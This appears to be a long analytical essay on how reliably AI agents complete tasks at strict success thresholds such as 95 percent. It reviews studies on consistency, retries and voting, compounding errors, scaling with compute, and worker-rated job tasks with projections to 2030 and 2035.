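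The study provides evidence of a slowdown in consistency on GAIA but very little evidence of a ceiling on the success rate, since success rates kept rising on both benchmarks. It doesn't compare time horizons at different thresholds, so it can't show whether a 95 percent horizon grows more slowly than a 50 percent one.

### Whether high accuracy makes the rest unimportant

An agent with 100 percent accuracy would need no separate test of consistency, because it would always succeed and could always be certain. Rabanser and colleagues accept this objection but consider it irrelevant for now, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and developers keep turning to harder ones. While agents still make mistakes, two with the same accuracy can differ in consistency as much as systems A and B do.

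In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting needs to be right 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time before the nature of its failures stops mattering. They don't believe agents built on language models are on track to reach that level.

These requirements are much stricter than 95 percent. An agent with a success rate of 80 percent would have to cut its failures by a factor of 200 to reach 99.9 percent, and by a factor of 20,000 to reach 99.999 percent. Testers would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure to confirm 99.9 percent. To confirm 99.999 percent, they would need about 300,000, which only records from actual use could supply. The blog post doesn't derive its range from data, and the range doesn't apply to most office work. For example, a coding assistant can be useful at 90 percent if a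 programmer reviews its suggestions.

The objection also gets stronger well before the success rate reaches 100 percent. At 90 percent, outcome consistency can be as low as 0.64, but it can't fall below 0.81 at 95 percent or below 0.96 at 99 percent. An agent that meets a 95 percent requirement across its tasks must therefore be fairly consistent. That still leaves open which tasks it fails and how much damage those failures do.

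Rabanser and colleagues also raise a second doubt about their own view: reliability may be rising slowly compared with accuracy but quickly in absolute terms. If the preprint's linear trend continued, agents would reach 100 percent reliability in three years. They reject that extrapolation because they expect each further "nine" of reliability (such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent) to be as hard as the last. This is reasonable, but it implies a delay rather than a plateau.

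They also address the objection that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. They reply that users can drop or reweight any score that doesn't suit their purpose. That is fair, but it means the single reliability score isn't necessarily the one that matters to an employer.

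### Retries, voting and checking

If a system falls short of 95 percent, its user may still reach that level by running it several times. How well this works depends on whether there is a way to tell good results from bad ones.

With a perfect check, such as a complete set of software tests, the user can retry until a run passes, and the success rate becomes pass@k. An agent with an 80 percent chance on every task reaches 96 percent with two attempts and 99.2 percent with three. Most checks are imperfect, and for those the gain is easiest to see in odds. Suppose that a check approves a share s of good results and a share f of bad ones, and the user keeps the first result that it approves. Then

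odds that the result is good = original odds × (s / f)

If a check approves every good result, it has to catch at least 79 percent of the bad ones to raise the success rate among approved results from 80 percent (odds of four to one) to 95 percent (19 to one). To reach 99.9 percent, it would have to catch 99.6 percent of them. Checking therefore moves the difficulty from the agent to the check, which works well for software with thorough tests but poorly for a legal opinion.

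This formula assumes the same chance of success on every task. On a task that the agent can't do, every retry is another chance for the check to approve a bad result. If the check wrongly approves one bad result in ten, there is a 65 percent chance that it will approve at least one in ten attempts. It is safer to allow a few attempts and then hand the task to a person. Retrying also requires that a failed attempt can be undone. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in the Princeton tests on τ-bench, and a second run doesn't correct a wrong refund that a customer has already received.

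The agent's own confidence would be the easiest check to use, but it is often a poor one. The Princeton researchers paired tasks an agent had completed with tasks it had failed, and measured how often the agent had stated higher confidence on the completed task. Guessing would score 50 percent. The agent with the highest success rate on GAIA scored 57 percent, and GPT-5.5 scored 76 percent. On τ-bench, setting aside the answers with the lowest confidence did not improve the success rate of most models.

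Voting doesn't require a way to check whether an answer is correct. The user runs the agent several times and takes the most common answer. This only works if answers can be compared, as they can on GAIA but not for a long report. If errors are independent and each run has an 80 percent chance of being right, a majority is right 90 percent of the time with three runs, 94 percent with five and 97 percent with seven. But voting can lower success on tasks the agent usually gets wrong. If each run has a 40 percent chance of being right and the wrong runs all agree, a majority of five is right only 32 percent of the time.

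For system A, a majority vote over five runs raises the success rate from 90 to 99 percent. For system B, voting changes nothing, because when it fails a task, it makes the same mistake in every run. GPT-5's results near its time horizon are closer to system B's. Voting doesn't change the outcome on tasks that GPT-5 always solves or always fails. On the other tasks, it helps where GPT-5 usually succeeds and hurts where it usually fails, so the overall success rate could stay close to 50 percent.

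Majority voting would lower accuracy on the reading questions that three models in the study by Vendrow and colleagues nearly always got wrong. With a 15 percent chance of success on each question, a vote over three runs would be right about 6 percent of the time, and the near-unanimous wrong answers would look reliable. A vote among the three models would not have helped either, since they all made the same mistake.

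## Controlled experiments: model size and the number of steps

Benchmarks compare models that differ in size, training and age, on tasks that differ in much more than length. An experiment can vary one factor at a time, such as the number of steps in a task or the size of the model, which makes it easier to see why a success rate falls short. But the tasks are usually artificial.

### A task that tests only execution

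*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured how many steps a model can carry out correctly when it already knows what to do. Each model received a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one or more of these words and had to look up their values and add them to a running total. The task supplied both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge (their values), so any mistake was one of execution. A run counted as a success only until the model's first mistake.

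Under the constant hazard model, with steps in place of minutes, a model that gets each step right with probability p can complete this many steps at a required success rate q:

H_q = ln q / ln p

For two levels of accuracy, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50 percent success | Steps at 95 percent success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 percent | 69 | 5 |
| 99.9 percent | 693 | 51 |

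Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent removes nine errors in ten, so the model can complete tasks ten times as long at either threshold, and the stricter one again causes only a delay. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would look like a plateau because it adds less than one percentage point.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 debate to argue that the current kind of language model is doomed, because the chance of an error-free answer shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. Both conclusions follow from the same formula. Which one matters in practice depends on whether p keeps rising from one model to the next, which the formula doesn't determine.

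### Larger models complete more steps

To test the effect of size, Sinha and colleagues used two families of open models, Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each model did 100 runs with one word per turn and had to answer without writing out its reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent success within 15 turns. It must therefore have averaged about 95 percent accuracy or less per turn. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50 percent.

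Larger models lasted for clearly more turns, and the benefit of extra size didn't seem to shrink, even though the task requires no knowledge that a small model lacks. Models were nearly perfect at looking up values and at adding numbers when each skill was tested separately. The difficulty was keeping track of the total while doing the lookups. Majority voting over several runs of a Gemma3 model helped only slightly, so a larger model has an advantage that voting can't replace.

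Sinha and colleagues had at most four sizes per family, so they sensibly didn't fit a scaling law. Smaller models also broke the required answer format more often, which accounts for some of their errors. Qwen3-8B, for example, tried to write out the addition inside the space reserved for the answer. The comparison of sizes uses a 50 percent threshold, so we can't tell from it whether the 95 percent horizon grew as quickly.

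### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on, although the formula assumes it is constant. Models might do worse because the conversation had become long, or because it contained their own earlier mistakes. To separate these two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, or with a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

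Both reasons mattered. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, but larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. When the history contained errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and more errors made it worse. This happened in larger models too. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far.

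Self-conditioning can't lower the share of error-free runs, and so can't put a ceiling on it, because a model has no mistakes of its own to copy until it makes its first one. It does reduce the chance of recovering, which matters in work where an agent can notice and repair an error. The researchers read annotated failures on three more realistic agent tests and judged that about 20 percent on GAIA, 33 percent on a shopping test and 48 percent on a test of household chores resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective.

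### The effect of reasoning before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the software removed old reasoning from the conversation. Asking models to check their earlier totals worked less well. Some filled their context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and others made mistakes while checking.

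Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words each model could add up with at least 80 percent success. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, managed no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

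If GPT-5's errors were independent, its error rate was about one in 9,750 steps and its 95 percent horizon was about 500 steps. Nobody has confirmed the 500-step figure, because the leading models did only 20 to 50 runs each, which is too few to show a success rate above 95 percent.

The results show that accuracy on a simple, well-defined step can go far beyond 99.9 percent, so language models don't have a general ceiling near 95 percent per step. These results are weaker evidence about real work, where an agent has many possible actions and some steps are much harder than others. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

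### Does success fall faster than independent errors predict?

Two studies from 2026 are more pessimistic. The larger, *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. It sorted the tasks into four groups by how long a person would need: up to five minutes, five to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and more than two hours. Each model attempted every task three times with each of two scaffolds. With the simpler scaffold, the average success rate was 76 percent on the shortest tasks, 60 and 51 percent on the next two groups, and 52 percent on the longest.

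Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. They treat the tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as about four times as long as the shortest ones, in steps rather than minutes. Independent errors would then give a success rate equal to the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, this predicts 33 percent, and the observed rate was 22. But the same calculation for all ten models gives a different picture:

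| Model | Short tasks, observed | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95 percent | 81 percent | 79 percent |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94 percent | 78 percent | 79 percent |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94 percent | 78 percent | 82 percent |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93 percent | 74 percent | 85 percent |
| Qwen3 32B | 81 percent | 43 percent | 44 percent |
| Qwen3 30B | 76 percent | 33 percent | 22 percent |
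| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 percent | 31 percent | 37 percent |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74 percent | 30 percent | 63 percent |
| Mistral Nemo | 54 percent | 8 percent | 12 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 percent | 0.4 percent | 2 percent |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted. On tasks of five to 30 minutes, which the researchers treat as twice as long as the shortest, six of the ten did worse than predicted, so the claim has some support there. If the longest tasks have eight times as many steps as the shortest, all ten models did better on them than they would have if errors were independent. Over the whole range, success fell more slowly than the constant hazard model predicts, as it does in METR's data.

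The design can't isolate the effect of the number of steps, because each group contains different tasks. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may require only four to eight actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit, the average software score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the average document score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

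Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed extra decline to correlated errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. They point out that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of the task in 1 percent of runs on the shortest tasks and 25 percent on the longest. But an agent that fails at the start hasn't had time to accumulate errors, so this is better evidence that the longer tasks were harder from the beginning.

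The mathematical argument in their appendix also gets the effect of correlated errors backwards. At a given error rate, correlation raises the chance of a perfect run. In a ten-step task with an average error rate of 10 percent per step, 35 percent of runs are free of errors if the errors are independent (0.9^10). If the errors are perfectly correlated, so that one run in ten goes wrong at every step and the others never do, 90 percent are free of errors.

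### A geometric law and its projections

The other study, Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, comes closer to a controlled experiment because it lengthens the same kind of task. Nine models tracked account balances, followed the value of a variable, applied a series of edits to a piece of text, or searched along a hidden chain by inspecting one link after another. The chain task is the most like an agent's work, since the model has to choose each action and can't plan the whole route in advance. This table gives the success rates of six of the models on it:

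| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 percent | 100 percent | 87 percent | 13 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 percent | 100 percent | 67 percent | 27 percent |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 percent | 93 percent | 67 percent | 0 percent |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 percent | 100 percent | 20 percent | 7 percent |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 percent | 47 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
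| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 percent | 7 percent | 13 percent | 33 percent |

Some of these declines are faster than independent errors would predict. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87 percent of eight-step chains. If errors were independent, it should have succeeded on about 75 percent of 16-step chains, but it succeeded on only 13 percent. The published rates appear to come from about 15 runs each, but chance is still unlikely to explain a gap that large.

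The cause is less clear. Across the whole study, 21 percent of runs included a reply that the software couldn't read as a valid action, and these became more common on longer tasks. Such replies can cause a sudden drop that has little to do with judgment. The last row is also odd, because a model shouldn't do better as the chain gets longer. The three proprietary models in the study are small, inexpensive models released in 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

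The study's main claim is that the success rate follows a geometric law, r^H, where r is the chance of getting one step right and H is the number of steps. This curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But independent errors would produce this same curve, so those 28 cases are evidence that errors compound at the normal rate.

Mittal also reports that degradation accelerates, citing a fall in accuracy per step from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third. But accuracy can fall even if the risk of going wrong at each step stays constant. An agent that has a 10 percent chance of going wrong at each step and cannot recover is still on track 90 percent of the time after one step and 35 percent of the time after ten. Showing acceleration would require evidence that, among runs still on track, the chance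 of going wrong at the next step rises as the run goes on.

The projections don't match the stated law either. Mittal reports an average r of 0.61 and projects success rates of 42 percent at eight steps and 24 percent at 100 steps. The geometric law with that r gives 2 percent at eight steps and practically zero at 100. No single value of r fits both projections, because an r that gives 42 percent at eight steps gives almost zero at 100. This may be because the projections average many separate curves, a few with an r very close to 1. Those few would keep the average high on long tasks and would also mean that some models were dependable on some of the tasks for 100 steps.

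The paper's strongest conclusion is that r levels off well below 1, which guarantees eventual collapse. But any r below 1 leads to failure on a long enough task, for people as well as machines. Progress would hit a ceiling only if r stopped rising in successive generations of models, and a single set of mostly older models can't show that. Among the open models, r rose with size, but its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was only 0.36, so size explained about 13 percent of the variation.

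To save money, software often shortens the conversation that an agent sees. In Mittal's experiment, this made success fall faster as tasks got longer. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite on their adding task, where hiding old turns removed errors that models would otherwise copy. The results probably differ because a model needs only the latest total to continue adding, while many other tasks depend on details from much earlier. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notebook for such details, but it didn't improve any of the ten models on long tasks.

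### Model size and consistent success

A search found no studies from 2026 that plot success at a strict threshold, such as 95 percent, against model size or training compute. The closest evidence is about consistency. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on questions worded in several ways. Larger models were more accurate and changed their answers less often when the wording changed. Reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency, but even the reasoning models remained noticeably unstable.

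*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks that require long chains of dependent calls to other software. Each model attempted every task five times. The share of tasks completed on all five attempts (pass^5) was 26.3 percentage points below the average success rate for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and only 1.8 to 3.8 points below it for the leading models. A model with a 90 percent chance of success on every task would show a gap of 31 points. The leading models therefore succeed on nearly the same tasks every time, like system B in the previous section.

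Here, better models lost less than weaker ones under a strict consistency requirement, the opposite of what we would expect if progress slowed at strict thresholds. But the developers haven't published these models' sizes, and the leading models differ from the small ones in more than size.

No model on the benchmark solved more than 92.3 percent of the tasks even once in five attempts, so neither greater consistency nor retrying up to five times could have raised any of them to 95 percent. The remaining tasks were either too hard for the models or faulty.

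### Training compute and success rates

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a better measure than size because it also reflects the amount of training data. An early sign that it predicts success rates came from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before training finished, OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The prediction relied on a simple power law:

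−(average log of the success rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. When success is nearly certain, the left side is approximately the failure rate. The formula implies that the failure rate keeps falling toward zero as compute grows, and that a large enough model would pass any success threshold below 100 percent.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. A minimum rate of careless errors would first appear on these problems, since other failures are rare there. However, one inaccurate prediction about one model from 2023 is very weak evidence that such a minimum exists.

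A later study, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025), did fit a floor. It used Pythia, a family of small open models, and its formula included a constant to represent errors that more compute doesn't remove. On school mathematics problems with one attempt each, the constant was about 2, which corresponds to a maximum success rate of about 14 percent. With separate terms for model size and training data in place of compute, the constant rose to 3.87 and the maximum fell to about 2 percent. Newer models have scored around 95 percent on the same benchmark, so a fitted ceiling can reflect one way of training models, or one choice of equation, and not a limit on later models. With 100 or more attempts per problem, the constant disappeared.

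*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links time horizons to compute by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Training methods within a family are nearly the same. On logarithmic scales, the 50 percent horizon rose with compute in an approximately straight line over about four orders of magnitude. Ten times as much compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long, so doubling the horizon took about 4.6 times as much compute.

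This is far less than the 90-fold increase that Fogelson and colleagues derived from scaling laws for training loss. But the data are limited. Whitfill and colleagues imputed the Qwen horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. The line bent downwards slightly for the largest models. Part of the bend may have come from training all the Llama models on the same amount of text, since correcting for this made the fit straighter.

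If the ratio between horizons doesn't change with compute, these figures give a rough estimate of the compute needed to meet a strict threshold. To raise success on tasks of a given length from 50 to 95 percent, a model needs a horizon 13.5 times as long under the constant hazard model, or 30 times as long under the logistic curve used earlier. With unchanged training methods, that would take about 300 times as much compute in the first case and 1,800 times as much in the second. Better methods reduce the compute needed, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that they have had the same effect as multiplying compute by 3.5 every year.

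Whitfill and colleagues forecast the 80 percent horizon without fitting it to compute. They assumed that horizons grow in proportion to compute and that OpenAI's compute growth slows from about 2028, in line with the company's own plans. In their forecast, the 50 percent horizon reaches a month of human work in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80 percent horizon reaches it seven years later than the old trend suggests. These dates look too late, because METR's results from November 2026 show horizons growing about twice as fast as the old trend.

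The reason the delay is longer at 80 percent would still apply if compute growth slowed. Suppose the 80 percent horizon is always a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, a gap of two doublings. At seven months per doubling, the 80 percent horizon reaches any given length 14 months after the 50 percent horizon does. If the doubling time rises to 14 months before the 80 percent horizon reaches that length, the remaining wait doubles, even though the ratio hasn't changed.

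## Worker evaluations: success rates on thousands of job tasks

Most paid work is very different from adding numbers or following chains of links. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested language models on ordinary job tasks and asked people with experience of each job to judge the results. The July 2026 version of the study, from MIT FutureTech, covers 6,648 text-based tasks, 41 models and 60,845 ratings.

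The title contrasts two ways automation could arrive. In a crashing wave, success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, so models quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, task length matters much less, and success rates climb gradually on short and long tasks alike. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide. This gives workers more warning, but it also means that success rates could take years to get from 60 to 95 percent.

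### How workers rated the models

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The researchers used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a text-only model could cut a worker's time by at least 10 percent, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then turned each task into concrete scenarios of up to about 150 words that contained all the information needed for an answer. One five-minute scenario requires three restaurant checks for a party of five, with a happy-hour discount and different taxes on food and alcohol. A week-long one requires a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. All the models received the same instructions and could write up to 700 words.

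The raters lived in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rated answers from five models, without knowing that the answers came from AI, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours. The researchers threw out and replaced about 43 percent of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and repetitive ratings.

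Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. Scores of 1 to 3 meant the answer was not useful, and scores of 4 to 6 meant it was useful after editing. Answers that needed no edits scored 7 if their quality was minimally sufficient, 8 if it was average and 9 if it was superior.

### Two thresholds, two kinds of strictness

The main analysis counts a score of 7 or more as a success. Raising this quality threshold lowers the success rate of the same answers considerably:

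| Quality threshold | Success rate, all models | Time for frontier failure rates to halve | Doubling time of the horizon | Projected success rates by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient (7 or more) | 60 percent | 2.2 to 2.8 years | 2.7 months | 88 to 97 percent |
| Average (8 or more) | 49.7 percent | 2.3 to 3.1 years | 2.4 months | 85 to 96 percent |
| Superior (9) | 27 percent | 3.2 to 4.5 years | 1.6 months | 78 to 91 percent |

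Lowering the quality threshold has the opposite effect. At least 90 percent of the answers scored 4 or more, so even this mixture of old, new, large and small models met a 90 percent accuracy threshold for users willing to edit. Some of the failures were minor. One model added the full $6 price of a shared starter to each of two restaurant checks. A waiter who noticed could correct that in seconds, but a restaurant that sent out the checks without reading them would overcharge its customers.

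The required success rate is separate from the required quality, and raising it shortens the tasks that models can do reliably enough. The best models of each quarter produced work of sufficient quality on about 60 percent of hour-and-a-half tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the task length at which they succeeded 80 percent of the time never exceeded about five minutes. An employer who required 80 percent success on hour-long tasks would have rejected all of these models, even though they were improving.

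### Why a ten-point gain lengthens the horizon 43-fold

The feasible length is so short because task length has little effect on success. Across all models, making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27, which takes a success rate of 60 percent down to about 53 percent. A user therefore has to choose far shorter tasks to raise the success rate noticeably.

It also makes the horizon grow very fast. A rise from 60 to 70 percent adds 0.44 to the log-odds. Dividing that by 0.27 gives 1.64, so tasks can become 10^1.64 (about 43) times as long before the success rate falls back to 60 percent. If the slope is constant, the horizon at every other accuracy threshold also becomes 43 times as long. Over 15 months, that is 5.4 doublings, or one every 2.8 months.

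The published doubling time of 2.7 months comes from a separate fit to the frontier models, which have a slightly steeper slope:

log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(T) + 0.411 × R

T is the task length in minutes, and R is the model's release date in years after the start of 2023. Doubling the task length lowers the log-odds by 0.093, and a year of progress raises them by 0.411, so 2.7 months of progress offsets a doubling.

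This equation puts the 80 percent horizon at a few seconds in spring 2024 and two to four minutes in summer 2025. Both figures are extrapolations, because only about 1 percent of the tasks were shorter than six minutes. The 50 percent horizon for summer 2025 is roughly 1,000 to 2,000 hours, also far outside the data. The 80 percent horizon is therefore about 1/32,000 of the 50 percent horizon, compared with a tenth to a quarter in METR's results.

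Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates for this reason. If the curve were almost flat, a tiny upward shift would produce a very short doubling time while automating almost nothing new. Nguyen and Fithian, who cite this study as a case where human time predicts AI success poorly, likewise argue more generally that a big jump in the horizon between two systems is misleading if their success rates hardly differ at both the old horizon and the new one.

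The estimated doubling time was unstable across versions of the study. It was 3.8 months in the March 2026 version, which had about 17,000 ratings, and 29 percent shorter in the July version. The estimated time for failure rates to halve changed by only 9 to 14 percent between the two versions.

Doubling times can even be misleading about how long a strict requirement delays adoption. If the slope is constant, it cancels out, and the delay between two accuracy thresholds is their difference in log-odds divided by the yearly gain in log-odds. For the frontier models in this study, going from 50 to 80 percent takes 3.4 years (1.39 / 0.411), and going from 50 to 95 percent takes 7.2 years. On METR's tasks, the logistic curve used earlier gave delays of 16 and 35 months at a doubling time of seven months. The horizon doubles more than twice as fast on the MIT tasks, yet a strict requirement causes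 a delay about two and a half times as long, because each doubling raises success rates far less.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how long better quality takes. The drop in the overall success rate from 60 to 49.7 percent is 0.42 in log-odds, or about a year of progress at the frontier pace. Going from sufficient to superior quality takes about 3.4 years.

Mertens and colleagues write that progress is even faster at the higher quality thresholds. The doubling times support this, but failure rates take longer to halve at those thresholds, partly for a mathematical reason. If the log-odds of success rise by 0.411 a year, the failure rate halves in about 0.69 / (0.411 × p) years, where p is the current success rate. That is 2.8 years at 60 percent success and 1.7 years near 100 percent, so the failure rate halves more slowly at a threshold that most answers still fail to meet,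 even if the log-odds are rising just as quickly.

### Larger models and newer models

The study can separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of its release date. This table, calculated from the published regressions, compares models above and below 100 billion parameters, and models released before and since the start of 2025 (the gains are calculated before rounding):

| Task length | Smaller | Larger | Gain in points | Older | Newer | Gain in points |
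| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 63 percent | 73 percent | 10 | 63 percent | 71 percent | 8 |
| 1 hour | 59 percent | 67 percent | 9 | 58 percent | 66 percent | 9 |
| 10 hours | 53 percent | 60 percent | 7 | 51 percent | 60 percent | 9 |
| 100 hours | 48 percent | 52 percent | 5 | 44 percent | 54 percent | 9 |

Larger models improve on smaller ones most on short tasks, while newer models improve on older ones about equally at all task lengths. Both patterns hold when the researchers account for size and release date together, and at the two higher quality thresholds. The researchers suggest that long tasks may require extra training in combining many short steps, which size alone doesn't provide.

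Extra size helps more at a stricter accuracy threshold. At 60 percent success, the smaller models have a horizon of about 37 minutes and the larger ones about ten hours, 17 times as long. At 50 percent, the larger models' horizon is five times as long as the smaller models'. If strict requirements slowed progress as models grew, the gain would be smaller at the stricter threshold.

The researchers tested whether the slope for frontier models changed with release date and found no significant change. If the slope is constant, a strict threshold causes a delay rather than a slowdown. But the test isn't very powerful. Its 95 percent confidence interval includes a flattening of more than a quarter in a year, which would slow progress at strict thresholds considerably.

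### Why METR's curve is steeper

When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 1.08, four times as much as on their own tasks. The real difference may be larger, since METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling for individual models, or 2.0 per tenfold increase. The 1.08 figure is probably lower because it comes from a single curve fitted to models of very different ability, which flattens the slope.

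Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for why METR's curve is steeper than the MIT curve. METR's suite includes actions that take a few seconds and almost always succeed, which could make its curve steeper, but removing the shortest tasks only reduced the slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the raters' time estimates would flatten the MIT curve. However, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a true slope of 1.08 into 0.27, which the researchers consider implausible. Fitting all 41 models together could also have flattened the MIT curve, but separate curves for each model were not generally steeper.

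The researchers think the remaining factor, the tasks themselves, may be the most important. METR's tasks are relatively deterministic, such as finding a subtle bug, while many job tasks have no single right answer and draw on a wider mix of skills. In the study's theoretical model, one fatal error at any linked step ruins the result, and the slope depends on how quickly the number of these steps grows with task length. If longer tasks add few such steps, the success rate barely falls.

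The slope varies between occupations. In half of the 22 job families, longer tasks had significantly lower success rates, with slopes from 0.14 for office work to 0.39 for personal care. In the other half, including legal work and healthcare, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Legal tasks had the lowest average success rate, 49.8 percent, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, 69 percent. The researchers excluded purely physical tasks, so the 69 percent covers only work such as writing a repair plan.

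But the difference in subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of only 0.29. The test's format probably matters more. The model reads a short, self-contained scenario and writes at most 700 words, whether the task would take a person five minutes or a week. For the week-long leadership programme, it writes an outline and never has to run a meeting, chase up missing information or deal with the consequences of an early mistake. The researchers acknowledge the word limit but argue that it should, if anything, make the slope steeper, since long tasks would suffer most. That would be true if raters marked answers down for being short. But the limit also gives the model about as few chances to make a mistake on a long task as on a short one, which would flatten the slope.

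METR ran into the same problem with questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50 percent only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR suspected that longer videos don't require more steps, because the questions stay about the same length. It therefore excludes benchmarks on which most models have a slope below 0.25 per doubling of length, and recommends reporting percentage scores where length predicts difficulty poorly. The MIT slope is about 0.08 per doubling, so METR wouldn't calculate a time horizon from the MIT data.

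Disagreement between raters is another possible cause. Mertens and colleagues expect noise in the ratings to have little effect on their estimates, but random mistakes by raters pull all success rates towards the middle. Suppose raters wrongly rejected 20 percent of good answers and wrongly accepted 20 percent of bad ones. A true slope of about 0.55 would then look like 0.31, and a perfect model would score only 80 percent. The real error rate is unknown. All the answers came from language models, so we also don't know what share of a competent worker's answers the same raters would have accepted. Until someone measures that, we can't be sure that a score of 95 percent is possible on this test.

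### Projections to 2030 and 2035

Mertens and colleagues project that, if the recent pace continues, success rates on most of these tasks will reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030 at sufficient quality. They expect near-perfect rates at average quality by about 2035. For a task of median length, their fitted equation gives a success rate of 80 percent at the end of 2026, 95 percent in autumn 2030 and 99 percent in autumn 2034. The rise from 95 to 99 percent therefore takes about as long as the rise from 80 to 95 percent.

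These projections show no ceiling because the equation doesn't allow one. Its log-odds rise by the same amount every year, so the projected success rate always approaches 100 percent. The researchers got similar projections when they repeated the analysis with a different curve, based on the kind of survival model that Ord used. But that curve also approaches 100 percent, so the check doesn't test for a ceiling either.

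The data also can't show whether success rates have a ceiling, because they include almost no rates near 100 percent. At the start of the study period, the fitted success rate was 67 percent on six-minute tasks and 44 percent on tasks of about 120 hours, and nearly all the tasks lay between those lengths. For tasks of an hour and a half, two curves could both rise from 60 to 71.5 percent over the 15 months, one with no ceiling and the other with a ceiling of 90 percent. Halfway through the period they would differ by about 0.2 percentage points, which is too little for a survey of this size to detect. By the start of 2030, the first would reach 94 percent and the second 88.

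Mertens and colleagues call their projections an upper bound because computing power, hardware and algorithms may improve more slowly in future. That now looks too cautious about the pace of progress, since METR's horizons have continued to grow faster than their original trend since August 2025, the date of the newest models in the study. The missing ceiling is a more serious reason to doubt the high end of the projections, and that reason would still apply if progress were faster.

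Even accurate projections would not measure how much work AI takes over. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray's article for MIT's business school, Mertens warns against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that companies can or should automate today. The study gave the models all the information they needed, but in a workplace that information may be incomplete, hard to connect to the model or subject to regulation.

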